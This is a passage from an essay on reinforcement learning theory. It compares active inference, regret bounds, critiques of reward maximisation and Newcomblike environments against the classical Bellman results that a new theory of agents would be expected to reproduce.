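The bound goes to 0 if β grows with T fixed, but not if T grows with β fixed. Suppose the agent chooses once between a room that contains a single reward of 1 and a room with no reward, where a light turns on or off at random at every step. Over T steps the light adds T ln 2 to the entropy, so the agent chooses the room with the light when T ln 2 exceeds β, which at β = 100 means from T = 145 onwards. The loss of total reward therefore tends to 0 if β goes to infinity first, and to 1 if T does. But the loss per step is at most (ln S)/β for every T, so it tends to 0 in either order. Whether active inference recovers the classical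 result for long lifetimes depends on whether that result concerns total or average reward.

The recursive agent matches the Bellman solution on every finite horizon, including in Hutter's postponement example, so for large β it waits until the last step of its life.

The test is also easy to pass, because the argument for the bound works for any theory that adds a limited bonus to β times the reward. For example, an agent that maximised β times its reward plus one point for every visit to a blue room would also become Bellman-optimal as β grew. So the theorem shows that active inference is compatible with reward maximisation, but it is little evidence for the entropy term in particular.

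### Four possible targets

Da Costa and colleagues assume that the agent knows its environment. For agents that must learn, the classical theory offers other results to match.

| Target | What a matching theory inherits | What its agents may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Known finite decision process | Bellman's equation and its optimal policies | Learn badly, or not at all |
| Learnable class as γ goes to 1 | Normalised regret that goes to 0 in every environment of the class | Abandon a good option forever at any fixed γ |
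| Fixed γ as time grows | Nearly optimal choices in the distant future | Waste the first trillion steps or fall into a trap |
| Finite-time regret | A limit on losses over a given lifetime | Fail outside a narrow class |

A new theory should at least match the case where the process is known. Increasing patience causes no problems in that case, by Blackwell's theorem. This requirement can also rule out some theories, since standard active inference fails it with only two steps to plan.

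Learning a learnable class is a more demanding target, and it fits classical theory well because Bayes-optimal agents with a positive prior weight on every environment meet it. Infra-Bayesianism also meets it when each of its laws contains a single environment. However, this target sets no standard for classes that are not learnable, such as those with unavoidable traps.

Requiring eventual optimality at a fixed γ would rule out part of the classical theory, because neither the Bayes-optimal bandit agent nor AIXI achieves it. Inq does, and AIQI comes within any chosen ε, but a theory that had to match them would be as vulnerable to traps as they are and would gain no guarantee about any particular lifetime.

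A finite-time bound removes the ambiguity about the order of limits because it covers every way the quantities can grow. For a bandit with K arms, the best guarantee on regret over T steps is about √(KT), ignoring constants, so the loss per step is about √(K/T). With 100 arms and 10,000 steps, this is 0.1. The loss goes to 0 if T grows with K fixed, but not if K grows with T fixed, and it stays at 0.1 if T is always 100 times K.

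It also implies the result for patient agents. Normalised discounted value is a weighted mean, across all T, of the average reward over the first T steps, so an agent that meets the bound for every T has a normalised regret of at most about 0.89 × √(K(1 − γ)). For 10 arms, this upper limit is about 0.028 at γ = 0.9999, and it goes to 0 as γ goes to 1.

It therefore seems reasonable to require a new theory to agree exactly with Bellman in known finite processes, and to give a finite-time bound close to the classical one wherever the classical theory has one. The password game shows that very broad classes have no useful bound of this kind. For the broad classes that are still learnable, regret as γ goes to 1 is a better fallback than eventual optimality, because it counts the agent's early mistakes.

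### Goals and states that do not fit

All four targets come from reinforcement learning, and some researchers in the field doubt its foundations. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, criticise three habits of the field. It has a standard model of environments, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. It treats learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop learning. It also assumes that every goal can be expressed as maximising reward.

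Bowling and colleagues proved in 2023 that a Markov reward function can express an agent's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and the fifth concerns time. One axiom requires that the agent can compare any two experiences, such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Another, called independence, excludes some common attitudes to risk.

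The economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known example. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both choices, the options differ only in 11% of cases, where one pays $1 million for certain and the other pays $5 million with probability 10/11. No assignment of utilities to the prizes can produce both preferences, so no reward function can either.

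Abel and colleagues describe Markov decision processes, problems with solutions and reward maximisation as important special cases, so a new theory would still have to reproduce Bellman's results for agents whose goals satisfy the axioms, though not for people with Allais's preferences. They go further in their criticism of learning as a search, asking whether regret still makes sense for agents that adapt forever. This question affects three of the four targets, which compare the agent with a best policy.

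In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) question the Markov assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. If the state leaves something out, an agent can improve its situation by organising its surroundings, as people do when they tidy a desk or write in a notebook. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that reward maximisation explains such behaviour poorly, and propose a second principle, coherence, a drive towards a good fit between the agent and its environment.

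Their practical argument concerns learning. Suppose an agent sees a red or blue light and must name the colour two steps later, but can act only on what it currently sees. By guessing, it is right half the time. If it could leave a marker on the table for red and none for blue, it would always be right. But leaving the marker is useless until the agent has learned to read it, and reading it is useless until the agent leaves it reliably, so a learner that tries one change at a time sees no benefit from either.

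The usual reply is that the classical theory applies if histories count as states, because an agent's entire history always satisfies the Markov assumption. Harutyunyan and colleagues answer that this still treats the agent as separate from a world that exists independently of it. Learning about each history separately is also impractical, because no history ever repeats. After 100 observations of a light that is either red or blue, there are about 10³⁰ possible histories.

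However, Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that organising one's surroundings may, and should, lead to more reward. They object to reward as the driving principle of the behaviour, which doesn't rule out a target that only specifies how much reward the agent should earn. They also treat the Markov case as a special case of coherence. So far they have only sketched the mathematics, which replaces real numbers with complex ones, and it is too early to say whether the theory would recover Bellman's equation.

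### Environments that respond to the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) considers rewards that depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. For example, a self-driving car might learn from a trial that careful driving is best. But once many such cars are on the road, other drivers learn that the cars are careful and cut them off.

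The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one that contains 5. A predictor who knows the agent's policy has put 10 in the closed box with probability p, where p is the probability that the agent takes only that box. Taking one box therefore earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. The whole policy earns

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

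so it is best always to take one box, which earns 10.

Bellman's equation fails here because it requires the value of the best policy to equal the value of the best action under that policy. If the agent always takes one box, its policy is worth 10, but taking both boxes once would earn 15.

Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. If such a learner tries every action infinitely often and its estimates become accurate, it can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy, meaning that every action it takes is best given the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which earns 5. A learner that never tried taking both boxes could take one box forever and earn 10. Endless exploration, which helps in a bandit, therefore prevents the learner from converging to the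 optimal policy here.

The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, both actions lose 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of the first action, and the first action also earns 1. The best policy has p = 0.505 and earns about 0.5. The first action is better by 1 for every p, so the only ratifiable policy always takes it and earns −24. In other problems, some learners never settle on any policy.

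Bell and colleagues qualify these results. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor guesses the action directly, with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, which makes the problem an ordinary decision process. With 90% accuracy, taking one box earns 9 and taking both earns 6, so a learner will take one box. Some learners also find the best policy when it is ratifiable, such as mixing evenly in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy. Philosophers still debate whether a rational choice must be ratifiable, and those who think it must would not count taking both boxes as a failure.

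Bell and colleagues also expect most real environments to depend only partly on the policy. Suppose the predictor consults the policy with probability λ and otherwise leaves the closed box empty. Always taking one box then earns 10λ, while taking both earns 5. If λ is at most 1/2, this weak dependence on the policy does no harm, because the learner's only possible limit is optimal. If λ is 0.6, the learner earns 1 less than the optimum in that limit.

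If rewards and transitions do not depend on the policy, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process and Bellman's result still holds. We can therefore reasonably expect a theory that also covers Newcomb's problem to reproduce this result. We should expect it to reproduce the behaviour of value-based learners only in these ordinary processes, because a theory that matched that behaviour everywhere would also have to accept the policy that earns −24.
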